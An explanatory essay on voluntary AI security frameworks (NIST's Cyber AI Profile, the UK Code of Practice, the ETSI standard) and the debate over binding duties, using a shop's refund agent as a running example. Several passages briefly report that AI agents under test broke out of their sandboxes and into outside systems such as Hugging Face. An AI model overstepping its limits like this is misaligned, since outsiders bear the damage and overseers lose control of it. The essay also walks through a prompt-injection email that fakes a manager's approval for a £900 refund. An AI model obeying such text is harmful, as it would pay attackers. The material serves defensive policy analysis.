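# Voluntary cybersecurity frameworks for AI and whether they leave organisations exposed to attackers

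## What voluntary AI security frameworks ask organisations to do

Voluntary cybersecurity frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) are published standards, guidance and pledges on protecting AI systems from attackers who try to break into, steal from or misuse them. No law requires organisations to follow these frameworks. Public bodies wrote several of the most detailed ones. In the United States the main author is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In Britain it is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

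People disagree about whether voluntary frameworks are enough. Some would keep them voluntary, while others would replace them with binding duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Still others think the frameworks' content matters more than their legal status, since measures borrowed from ordinary IT security may miss attacks that only work on AI.

Voluntary frameworks also differ in how they work. A published standard lists measures that any organisation can adopt. A company pledge, such as the White House accord, is a promise by named firms about their own conduct, so outsiders can at least compare the promise with what the firms later do. In an information-sharing scheme, as in the AI playbook of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), members pass details of threats and weaknesses to other defenders, usually in confidence. Such schemes have little to do with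 how anyone builds a system. A standard can fail because nobody adopts it, a pledge because a signatory breaks it, and a sharing scheme because its members, however many there are, send in nothing useful. Most of the detailed security advice is in the published standards.

### The attacks the frameworks address

Suppose an online shop handles customer service with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders and can issue refunds through the shop's payment provider. The shop rents the underlying language model from an AI company and accesses it over the internet. The shop wrote the agent's instructions itself and connected the agent to the inbox, order database and payment system.

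NIST maintains a reference vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers both predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft revision under the same title (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), with comments open until 18 December. The main change is a focus on attacks on agentic systems, as NIST (2026) described it in its announcement, and the draft has a new index for those attacks alone. (The draft uses the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies have used as their name for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026.) The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It sets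 no requirements, but gives security teams, suppliers and standards committees a shared set of terms.

Prompt injection is probably the attack the shop should worry about most. An attacker places text where an AI system will read it, worded so that the system will follow the attacker's instructions. One email could be enough here if it complained about a broken lamp and then told the support agent that a manager had already approved a £900 refund to a new card. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. In the taxonomy's terms, this is an attack after deployment that requires very little capability, because the attacker needs only the shop's email address and not access to its network.

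The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent is able to do. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, Sotiropoulos lists "excessive agency" next to prompt injection among the common threats. He defines it as a system's ability to make decisions or take actions beyond its intended scope. An agent that can only draft replies will, if fooled, write a bad reply, while one with unrestricted use of the payment system can empty an account.

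In data poisoning, which happens earlier, an attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from network defence. A monitoring model keeps learning from each day's traffic. An attacker works out what sets off its alarm and repeatedly triggers it without harming the network. The model learns to treat the pattern as a false alarm and eventually stops alerting anyone to it. The shop would run the same risk if it retrained its agent on past complaints and refund decisions, because strangers write the complaints.

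In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises a component that other organisations install, such as a code package or a model file. Software has long had this problem, but AI systems have a longer supply chain. Megas and colleagues count all data as part of it, both the data a model is trained on and the data it processes in use, and recommend giving the origin of data the same weight as the origin of software and hardware.

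Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is mostly a problem for the AI company that rents the model to the shop, because the shop holds no weights itself. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Model extraction is a slower way to get a similar result. As Sotiropoulos explains, the attacker queries a model many times and builds an approximation from the answers. Protecting the weights requires access control and physical security, while slowing down extraction requires limiting how fast any one customer can send queries.

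### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile supplements NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which is also voluntary and is not specific to AI. The CSF sorts security work into six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy and responsibilities. Identify means knowing which assets the organisation has and what threatens them, and Protect covers the safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover deal with an attack in progress and its aftermath. The functions are divided into categories and then into 106 subcategories, each of which is a sentence describing a result. For example, PR.AA-05, which belongs to Protect, describes an organisation that defines, enforces and reviews access permissions and gives people only the access their jobs require (the principle of "least privilege").

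The CSF lists outcomes and lets organisations choose how to achieve them. A "community profile" marks which outcomes matter most in a given setting, and Megas and colleagues drafted one for AI. They assume the reader already runs a security programme and wants to know what AI changes. NIST is writing a separate series on controls, or specific security measures, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, with planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents.

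The draft looks at every subcategory from three angles, called focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their data, their suppliers and the other systems they rely on.
- Defend is about using AI for security work, for instance to sift through alerts, and about the new risks that come with doing so.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who themselves use AI, whether for convincing phishing emails and new malware or for agents that carry out whole phases of an intrusion.

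The shop's refund agent falls mainly under Secure. Thwart would matter even if the shop had no AI, because its staff would still receive the phishing emails.

Each subcategory gets a proposed priority under each focus area, so there are in principle 318 ratings. A 1 means high priority, to be tackled first as resources allow, and a 2 means moderate priority. A 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues warn does not mean low priority, since every subcategory deserves consideration. The same subcategory can have different ratings under different focus areas. For example, having a process for handling vulnerability reports is rated 3 under Secure but 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI are expected to exploit known flaws faster and at larger scale.

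Megas and colleagues acknowledge that setting NIST's priority ratings is "a subjective exercise", based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They drew on a literature review, a public workshop in April 2025 and three working sessions that August and September. They did not derive the ratings from counts of incidents or measurements of which controls stopped which attacks. That seems a reasonable way to start in a young field, but a priority of 1 reflects what a group of informed people thought important and shouldn't be read as a finding about effectiveness.

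Megas and colleagues repeat the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" through much of the draft, where they found nothing specific to AI to add. The phrase sometimes appears beside a top rating of 1. Tracking supplier risks, for example, is rated 1 under Secure, with a note that the method is largely the same whether or not a system uses AI. So for many outcomes, the advice is to do ordinary security work sooner.

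The more distinctive advice covers what AI systems may access and how to trace their actions. Megas and colleagues want organisations to give AI systems their own identities and credentials. They suggest sorting network traffic into four groups, so that AI tools' activity inside the network can be distinguished from human activity, routine automated jobs and outside traffic. They note that agents sometimes have permission to run arbitrary code, and advise organisations, in most applications, to limit this, isolate it, require approval and monitoring, or forbid it. They also note that it is harder to control what reaches the person asking when an AI model searches data by meaning, because the search returns whatever the model rates as relevant, while a conventional database query returns exactly the fields a programmer specified.

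The Profile is not final. The December 2025 document is an "initial preliminary draft", one stage before the first full public draft, and NIST warned in it that significant changes were possible. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, and in August it published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), whose catalogue entry still listed the Profile as a draft. In mid-November 2026 the project page, titled *Cyber SI Profile* under the new federal vocabulary, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", so organisations that want to follow the Profile still have only the preliminary text from December 2025.

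### The UK Code of Practice and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, is much shorter and blunter. Its 13 principles follow the stages of an AI system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function and performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
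| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities. |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

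Each principle has numbered provisions, most of them addressed to particular parties. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, "system operators" deploy one, and "data custodians" control the permissions and integrity of the data. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The shop is the system operator for its refund agent, and it is probably also a developer because it assembled the system, even though it trained no model.

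The Code follows standards bodies in using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it uses "may" for something that is merely possible. Adopting the Code is voluntary, but an organisation that chooses to comply must meet every "shall" provision, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains in *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*.

The Code pairs some requirements ("shall") with recommendations ("should"). It requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches, so an organisation could meet every logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. It requires testing before deployment, but only recommends independent testers. It recommends that developers and operators build in the means for a human to oversee the system, and requires technical measures to make that oversight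 work only if they are relying on it to reduce a risk. In each pair, the recommended step costs more and is often the one that would catch an attack.

Some of the requirements are also flexible. Operators shall apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may take into account the cost and their own tolerance for risk. Model weights appear in only one provision, under which developers shall put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. This gives very little guidance to a company whose weights are its main asset. Other provisions are exact, such as the one under which developers shall publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they release to others. A hash is a short value computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so a recipient can detect a tampered copy.

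The Code grew out of guidelines on secure AI development that the NCSC published in November 2023, written with CISA and endorsed by 19 international partners. DSIT turned the ideas into a draft code and consulted on it between 15 May and 9 August 2024. Of those who responded, 80% endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures show support among interested parties but are weak evidence of how many firms would follow the Code. In its response, the UK government added the principle on end of life and two groups, data custodians and affected entities. Respondents had also asked how to put the Code into practice, so the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) page also carries the Sotiropoulos guide, whose worked scenarios include a customer-service chatbot.

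From the start, the government meant the Code to become an international standard. It took both texts to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three European standards organisations recognised by the EU. ETSI first published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025. It then put a version through the longer procedure for a full European standard, EN 304 223, which involves consultation and a vote through national standards bodies. The front matter of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) gives the adoption date as 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw conflicting national standards.

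That deadline binds standards bodies, not firms. A European standard can gain legal force if a law relies on it, but the Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for the ETSI standard. ETSI (2026) announced the same 13 principles across the same five phases as the standard's source. Writing as a DSIT official in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall expected organisations that already knew the earlier specification to recognise the security principles. The UK government has promised to update its own Code to mirror the ETSI standard.

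### What the refund agent would need

An organisation that worked carefully through both documents would end up with a list of measures like this one. The middle column gives the Profile's subcategory and its priority under Secure, and the right-hand column gives the UK Code's provision and the verb it uses.

| Measure | Cyber AI Profile | UK Code |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent its own account, separate from any employee's | PR.AA-01, priority 1 | 6.1, shall (access controls in general) |
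| Limit what that account may do | PR.AA-05, priority 1 | 2.6, shall |
| Limit which customer data the agent can reach | PR.DS-10, priority 1 | 5.4, shall |
| Log the agent's actions | PR.PS-04, priority 1 | 12.1, shall |
| Make people answerable for the agent and able to oversee it | GV.RR-02, priority 3 | 4.1, should |
| Test the agent before launch and learn from the results | ID.IM-02, priority 3 | 9.2, shall |
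| Write a plan for when it goes wrong | ID.IM-04, priority 3 | 6.5, shall |

The documents agree most clearly on permissions. Under provision 2.6, the shop gives the agent only the access to other systems that its function requires, and assesses the risk of each grant. For refunds, the shop might decide that the agent's account can return money only to the card that paid for the order, never more than the order's price, and never more than £50 without a member of staff. Enforcing the £50 limit on the agent's account in the payment system is safer than writing it into the agent's instructions, because a well-worded email may get the agent to ignore its instructions but can't change what the payment system allows.

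Suppose the email about the broken lamp arrives and the model treats the line about the manager as genuine. The agent requests a £900 refund to a new card. The payment system rejects the request because this account cannot pay new cards or exceed £50, and the log records the attempt, which no honest complaint would have produced. If somebody reads the log, the shop can follow its incident plan. Megas and colleagues suggest that the plan include cutting back the model's access to data, tools or networks, using the logs to find the problem, and restoring a stable version of the model. The shop could switch off the refund tool, leave the agent answering questions about delivery times, and search the inbox for similar wording.

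The same email could have asked for another customer's address. Megas and colleagues write that an AI system with access to sensitive data always has the potential to leak it. The shop would therefore let the agent see only the orders of the person emailing, and would have the database enforce this, for the same reason as with the refund limit.

Other provisions cover the shop's dealings with outsiders. It shall check the AI company that supplies the model, and should make sure the company follows the Code. It shall re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. It shall tell customers where and how the system uses and stores their data. The shop will probably change the agent's instructions every few weeks, and it should keep a record of the changes, since an edit made to soften the agent's tone could also make the agent easier to fool.

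The £50 limit is invented, and neither document gives a figure or a way to choose one, so each shop has to decide for itself. A second shop could set its limit at £2,000 with no staff approval at any level, write down why it tolerates the risk, and make much the same claim to have followed the Code. Even the £50 limit applies only to each refund, so an attacker with forty genuine orders of £45 could send forty emails and collect £1,800. A daily cap would help, and the general wording about required permissions covers one, but the shop would have to think of it itself.

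Provision 2.2 goes further than any of this. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. In the example, the refund limit doesn't stop the model from being fooled, but it limits the money lost when that happens. Whether the agent as a whole withstood the attack depends on how "withstand" is defined, which the Code doesn't settle.

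### Complying with a text that nobody checks

Compliance with the Cyber AI Profile hardly means anything, because NIST calls it adaptable guidance and expects organisations to raise or lower the priorities according to their own circumstances. A company that says "we align with NIST's Cyber AI Profile" is telling customers only that it has read the document and acted on it in some way, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

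A claim to follow the UK Code is more informative, since in principle it means that the organisation meets every "shall" that applies to its role. But the organisation assesses its own compliance. Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify compliance, reasoning that standards bodies have their own process for this and that the certification industry has a part to play. A companion ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess an AI system against EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British trade association techUK.

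An agreed test would help with some provisions far more than others. An assessor can check in an afternoon whether a developer publishes hashes, whether an incident plan exists, and whether the refund account can pay a new card. To check whether a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", the assessor would have to attack it, and a failed attempt would show only that those particular attacks failed. I expect certification to favour what is easy to inspect, which is mostly documents and settings.

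In ETSI's announcement, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible committee, said that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design. But the UK government's Code, on which the standard is based, says that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers and operators apply controls. The shop would be safer relying on the Code's statement.

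Pressure to comply could still come from customers. Hall expects organisations to cite the European standard in supplier requirements and procurement, and to use it when they gather evidence for audits. Once a buyer writes the standard into a contract, it can sue a supplier that fails to meet it, even though no regulator is involved. This works best for large buyers such as government departments, which can insist on seeing test results before they sign. The online shop, which rents a model on the AI company's standard terms, will probably have to rely on the company's own assurances.

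## The case for keeping the frameworks voluntary

Defenders of voluntary frameworks think customer pressure and existing laws can together do most of what a new statute would do, at lower cost.

The UK government took roughly this position in its 2024 consultation on the draft Code, the *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. It considered regulation but put it off because it wanted to understand the evidence better and have other countries agree on baseline requirements first. A code that fed into an international standard would help build that agreement. With such a code, buyers would also know what to expect from developers, certification firms would have something to test against, and developers could compete on security.

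The case for voluntary frameworks came up at a US House subcommittee hearing on AI-related cyber incidents on 2 December 2026. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted Congress to examine existing laws before writing new ones. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the subcommittee, suggested that private organisations may need to lead the work on safeguards, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, pointed to the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency where he was once chief technologist. Other witnesses asked for new duties.

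### Speed

AI changes within months, so a rule written for last year's systems may protect nobody. Legislatures need years to pass or amend a rule. Burlison put the delay at two to three years, by which time the technology "will probably look entirely different" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). An agency can reissue guidance whenever it sees a need, and the UK government promised to review its Code when the technology or the risks changed. If all of that is true, guidance will keep up with attackers better than law can.

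The record only partly supports the claim that guidance is faster than law. Britain finished its Code fourteen months after the NCSC's guidelines, but the European standard took just over two years from the same starting point, which is within Burlison's range for a law. Guidance is quick when one department can publish it alone, but it slows down when many parties have to agree. Law also isn't always slow to update, because a statute can leave technical detail to a regulator, who can change it without going back to the legislature.

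### Candour

The victim of an attack often knows the most about how it happened, and other potential victims need those details within days. If a company expects its report to become evidence in a lawsuit, its lawyers will write it and leave out whatever they can. A confidential report that nobody can use against the company should therefore give defenders more useful information.

There is little direct evidence that fear of liability limits information sharing in AI security. Some comes from a guide that the UK government considered, in which AI developers would tell customers how they had secured a product. After talking to stakeholders, officials dropped the idea because of the burden on organisations and because it "could have brought about potential liability concerns". They also doubted that it would improve practice as much as a code. Fear of liability therefore helped to block one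 source of information, although the guide would have covered security measures rather than incidents.

Google gave an example of quick private cooperation in testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Its threat intelligence team found that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and planned to use it in a mass attack. Google told the maker directly, and the flaw had a patch before the attack could begin. But Google was reporting someone else's flaw. The candour argument is mainly about firms that report their own breaches, and they have much more to lose.

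The argument is also about punishment, but a legislature could require reports and bar regulators and plaintiffs from using them. Defenders of voluntary reporting would then have to show that compulsion alone makes reports worse, which is harder.

### Fit

An online shop with a refund agent and a company that trains frontier models face different attackers and have very different budgets. Any single rule would probably be too demanding for the shop or too weak for the developer. On this view, it is better to publish a common list and let each organisation decide how far to go, as NIST does with its adjustable priorities. The UK government had a similar worry, and checked whether each policy option would fall harder on some groups, weaken competition or make it harder for new firms to enter the market.

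This argument looks right for the shop. It counts against a uniform rule, but much less against a narrow one. The UK government partly conceded this in the same consultation, where it repeated its view that the most powerful AI systems will in future need "a highly targeted set of binding measures".

### Existing law

Burlison told the hearing, "I'd like to know where our existing laws are inadequate", and listed laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. Those laws mainly punish the attacker and do little about a company that left its systems easy to attack.

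Chilson argued that the law can already require operators to take reasonable care and hold them responsible when they don't, so Congress should rely on existing law first. He was discussing the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. He traced them to human decisions: "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". (A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing.) The same reasoning would cover a firm that let a human attacker in by setting permissions carelessly.

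People who agree on little else share the premise that existing law is enough for now. Lina Khan, who took a hard line on big technology companies as FTC chair, argued in September 2026 that prosecutors don't need new laws to pursue the heads of AI companies (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, said the same month that this was not the time for new laws (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

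However, one of Burlison's examples, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a gap. The Act, which is the main US hacking law, requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and Johnson notes that in many of the agent incidents no human had asked the agent to hack anything. The gap doesn't matter for an ordinary attacker, who intends to break in.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

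Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Suppose an American retailer announces that it follows the UK Code but keeps none of the logs the Code requires. The announcement is false and customers may have relied on it, so the FTC can bring a deception case without any AI law. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the agency can enforce the White House accord on the same grounds. A vague claim to "align" with the Cyber AI Profile would be hard for the FTC to prove false, and a company that makes no commitment gives the agency no promise to enforce.

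When a company has made no promises about its security, the FTC has to rely on unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. In the leading data-security case, hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details belonging to more than 600,000 customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat weak security as an unfair practice. The judges noted that the FTC's 2007 security guidebook had advised against many of the practices it accused Wyndham of. The guidebook was voluntary, but its advice made it harder for Wyndham to claim it had no warning.

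Section 5 has limits. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Under Ferguson it vacated the order the following year, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened innovation. By October 2026 the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over matters including agent safety controls, but the inquiry is still open and has not yet set a precedent.

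Private plaintiffs can sue for negligence if they believe an organisation failed to take reasonable care. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case brought after thieves stole the records of about 62,000 current and former employees, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer owed its staff reasonable care in protecting the personal data it kept on internet-connected systems. A published framework is an obvious standard for a judge or jury to use in deciding what was reasonable. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) raises the possibility that regulators and others will use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence, but this is a consultancy's guess about a draft.

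Some US states instead reward businesses for following a framework, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if it maintained a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which the Cyber AI Profile supplements, is one of the recognised frameworks. The Act is probably also the neatest answer to the complaint that law is slow, because businesses have a year to conform to the new version when a recognised framework is revised by its publisher, so new guidance can take effect in Ohio without a vote by legislators.

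Buyers and insurers can set their own security conditions. Since 2014 the UK government has required suppliers on certain contracts involving sensitive information to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic defences against common attacks. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, arguing that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The customer agreed to give up the policy. Neither example involves an AI framework, but similar clauses could cite one.

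All of this is hard to reconcile with the argument that voluntary frameworks encourage candour, because a frank incident report would be just as useful to the FTC, a plaintiff, or an insurer looking for a reason not to pay. Defenders of the voluntary approach who want both frankness and punishment need a way to stop frank reports from being used against the organisations that write them, and a confidentiality rule strong enough to do that would probably need legislation.

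### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began what amounts to a large test of fast voluntary cooperation. It considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it gave the model to selected defenders. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

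The 22 May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Patching was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By the May update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Maintainers seem to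 be short of time, and a legal duty to patch would not give them more. Anthropic recommended the basic controls that NIST and the NCSC publish, because these help even when a patch is late.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard, which then showed 421 patched flaws, with its detailed ledger, which showed 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels and the maintainers put 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic has since updated its counts. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust, and he thought there was "something fishy" about the data. Anthropic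 holds back details of unpatched flaws because they would help attackers. That is a fair reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check much of the programme while it is running.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a clear jump in the ability to exploit known flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure about the ability to find flaws, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability. It is therefore unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws needed this particular model. This uncertainty is a limited problem for the voluntary case, since the extra spending was also voluntary.

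Who got access to Anthropic's Mythos is a bigger problem. Two weeks after the launch, CISA had no access, though some other US government agencies did, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). POLITICO spoke to eight national cyber agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not yet been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A Federal Reserve vice chair said banks "of all sizes" were worried about access, according to GARP (2026), a risk managers' association.

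Anthropic narrowed the gap fairly quickly. At the start of June it was preparing to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). A day later it announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, which the first group had mostly lacked. In October it opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. Still, one company decided whose software would get attention first, and its restraint does not bind its competitors. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many of them to have similar models within six to twelve months and warned that they could release those models without safeguards.

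### What would show the view to be wrong

Several supporters of voluntary frameworks have said what would change their minds. Chilson accepts that a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks from frontier AI could follow if current law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms". Ferguson would consider new powers once product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient. The UK government kept regulation under consideration, and it has previously based mandatory security requirements on a code, the 2018 one for internet-connected consumer devices. One of its two reasons for waiting to regulate AI has also weakened, because a European standard now exists.

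Low uptake would undermine the argument from fit, which assumes that organisations choose measures from the list rather than ignore it. As a rough baseline, the UK government's consultation found that 47% of the surveyed organisations that used AI had no specific AI security practices. The survey covered only seven sectors, but if a similar survey a few years after the Code found much the same share, it would be hard to say that voluntary adoption was working.

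According to the candour argument, firms will talk about incidents when they don't fear punishment. The argument would fail if victims, journalists or researchers kept uncovering incidents that firms had told nobody about, particularly where those firms could have used a confidential sharing scheme.

Guidance would lose its main advantage over law if it were slow to revise. If NIST finishes the Cyber AI Profile after April 2027, more than two years after its public workshop, the guidance will have taken at least as long to write as a regulation would under Burlison's lower estimate.

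## The case for binding duties

Supporters of binding duties object that the organisations that most need voluntary frameworks can ignore them. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Chris Hughes, a security adviser at the software firm Endor Labs, said the NCSC guidelines that later grew into the UK Code were useful to organisations new to AI, but not very helpful to those that already had decent security. He thought the largest challenge was getting anyone to follow them, since suppliers "can choose to follow the guidance — or not".

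The case for binding duties rests on the harm that firms can cause to others when they ignore voluntary guidance.

### Who pays for a breach

When an attacker steals a firm's customer records, the firm pays for the investigation and repairs and loses some business. Customers deal with the fraud, and their banks refund part of it. Customers often can't avoid the risk by choosing a more careful company. EPIC, an American privacy group, told US officials that people largely have no choice but to entrust sensitive information to critical infrastructure companies.

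Suppose a firm's AI system has a 5% chance each year of a breach that would do £20 million in damage, an expected loss of £1,000,000 a year. The firm would bear £200,000 of this and outsiders the rest. A control that costs £300,000 a year would remove 80% of the risk.

| | Everyone together | The firm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the control | £1,000,000 | £200,000 |
| Loss the control prevents | £800,000 | £160,000 |
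| Cost of the control | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Net result of buying it | £500,000 gain | £140,000 loss |

A firm that considers only its own finances will reject the control, even if everyone there is careful and well informed. Clearer guidance wouldn't change the decision, because the firm already knows that the control works.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the firm's share of the loss. At 37.5% the firm breaks even, and above that it would buy the control without a law requiring it. Burlison and Chilson, who say existing law may be enough, in effect assume that lawsuits, the FTC and lost customers already push the share that high. The share probably varies a lot between firms and is hard to measure.

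A law could require the control, but the penalty has to be credible. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed £1.4 million to outweigh the £140,000 the firm saves by disobeying. The government could instead pay the firm a subsidy of a little over £140,000, or make it liable for more of the damage.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would hold developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It responds to cases like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had saved whatever tighter containment would have cost, and Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. No human attacker was involved, so the case is weak evidence of how well either company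 resists one, but it does show that outsiders can bear the losses from such incidents.

At a Reuters conference in December 2026, the chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz said that self-regulation by technology firms was not enough and that the makers of AI models should bear more responsibility, though he was unsure who should pay for attacks. The head of the delivery company UPS replied that businesses also have a duty to protect their own data, according to CFi.CN's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026).

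### What buyers cannot see

Customers can reward secure products only if they can recognise them. Suppose an online shop is choosing between two suppliers of customer-service agents. One has spent £300,000 on testing and access limits, while the other has only published a web page about its commitment to security. Both give similar demonstrations and claim to follow the UK Code, so the shop picks the cheaper product. The careful supplier then has to cut its security budget or lose sales. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay extra for a good one.

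AI probably makes the problem worse. Richard Beck of the British training company QA says that developers build AI systems from layers of open-source components, other firms' services and private datasets, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a flaw. In Beck (2025), *AI security is the new zero-day, and we’re not ready*, he adds that many AI projects give researchers nowhere to report a weakness, and that many vendors dismiss reports because the weakness doesn't fit the usual definition of a security flaw. He wants AI products to come with an "AI bill of materials" listing the dataset, the model's architecture and the components it depends on.

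All of this is a stronger argument for compulsory disclosure than for compulsory controls. If buyers had reliable information, they could do some of the regulator's work. But a bank's security team would get far more out of a bill of materials than a shop would.

### Attackers look for the weakest firm

In late 2026 one attacker spent about $5,000 on AI computing credits and broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, at roughly $50 each, according to CFi.CN's *AI黑客攻击成本仅50美元 企业损失到底谁来赔* (2026). At that price an attacker can try almost every company, so small firms seem less able to hope that they aren't worth the trouble. Attackers don't need to find new flaws either. One of the October 2026 incidents covered in Lake's *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (2026) was an attack through a decade-old flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

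Firms with weak security also endanger better-protected firms connected to them. Suppose a hospital has 20 suppliers with access to its network. Nineteen follow the UK Code, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker through. The twentieth ignores the Code and has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the hospital has about an 18% chance of an intrusion that year. Bringing the last supplier up to the standard of the others would cut this to under 10%, a larger reduction than the other nineteen could achieve even by eliminating their own risk.

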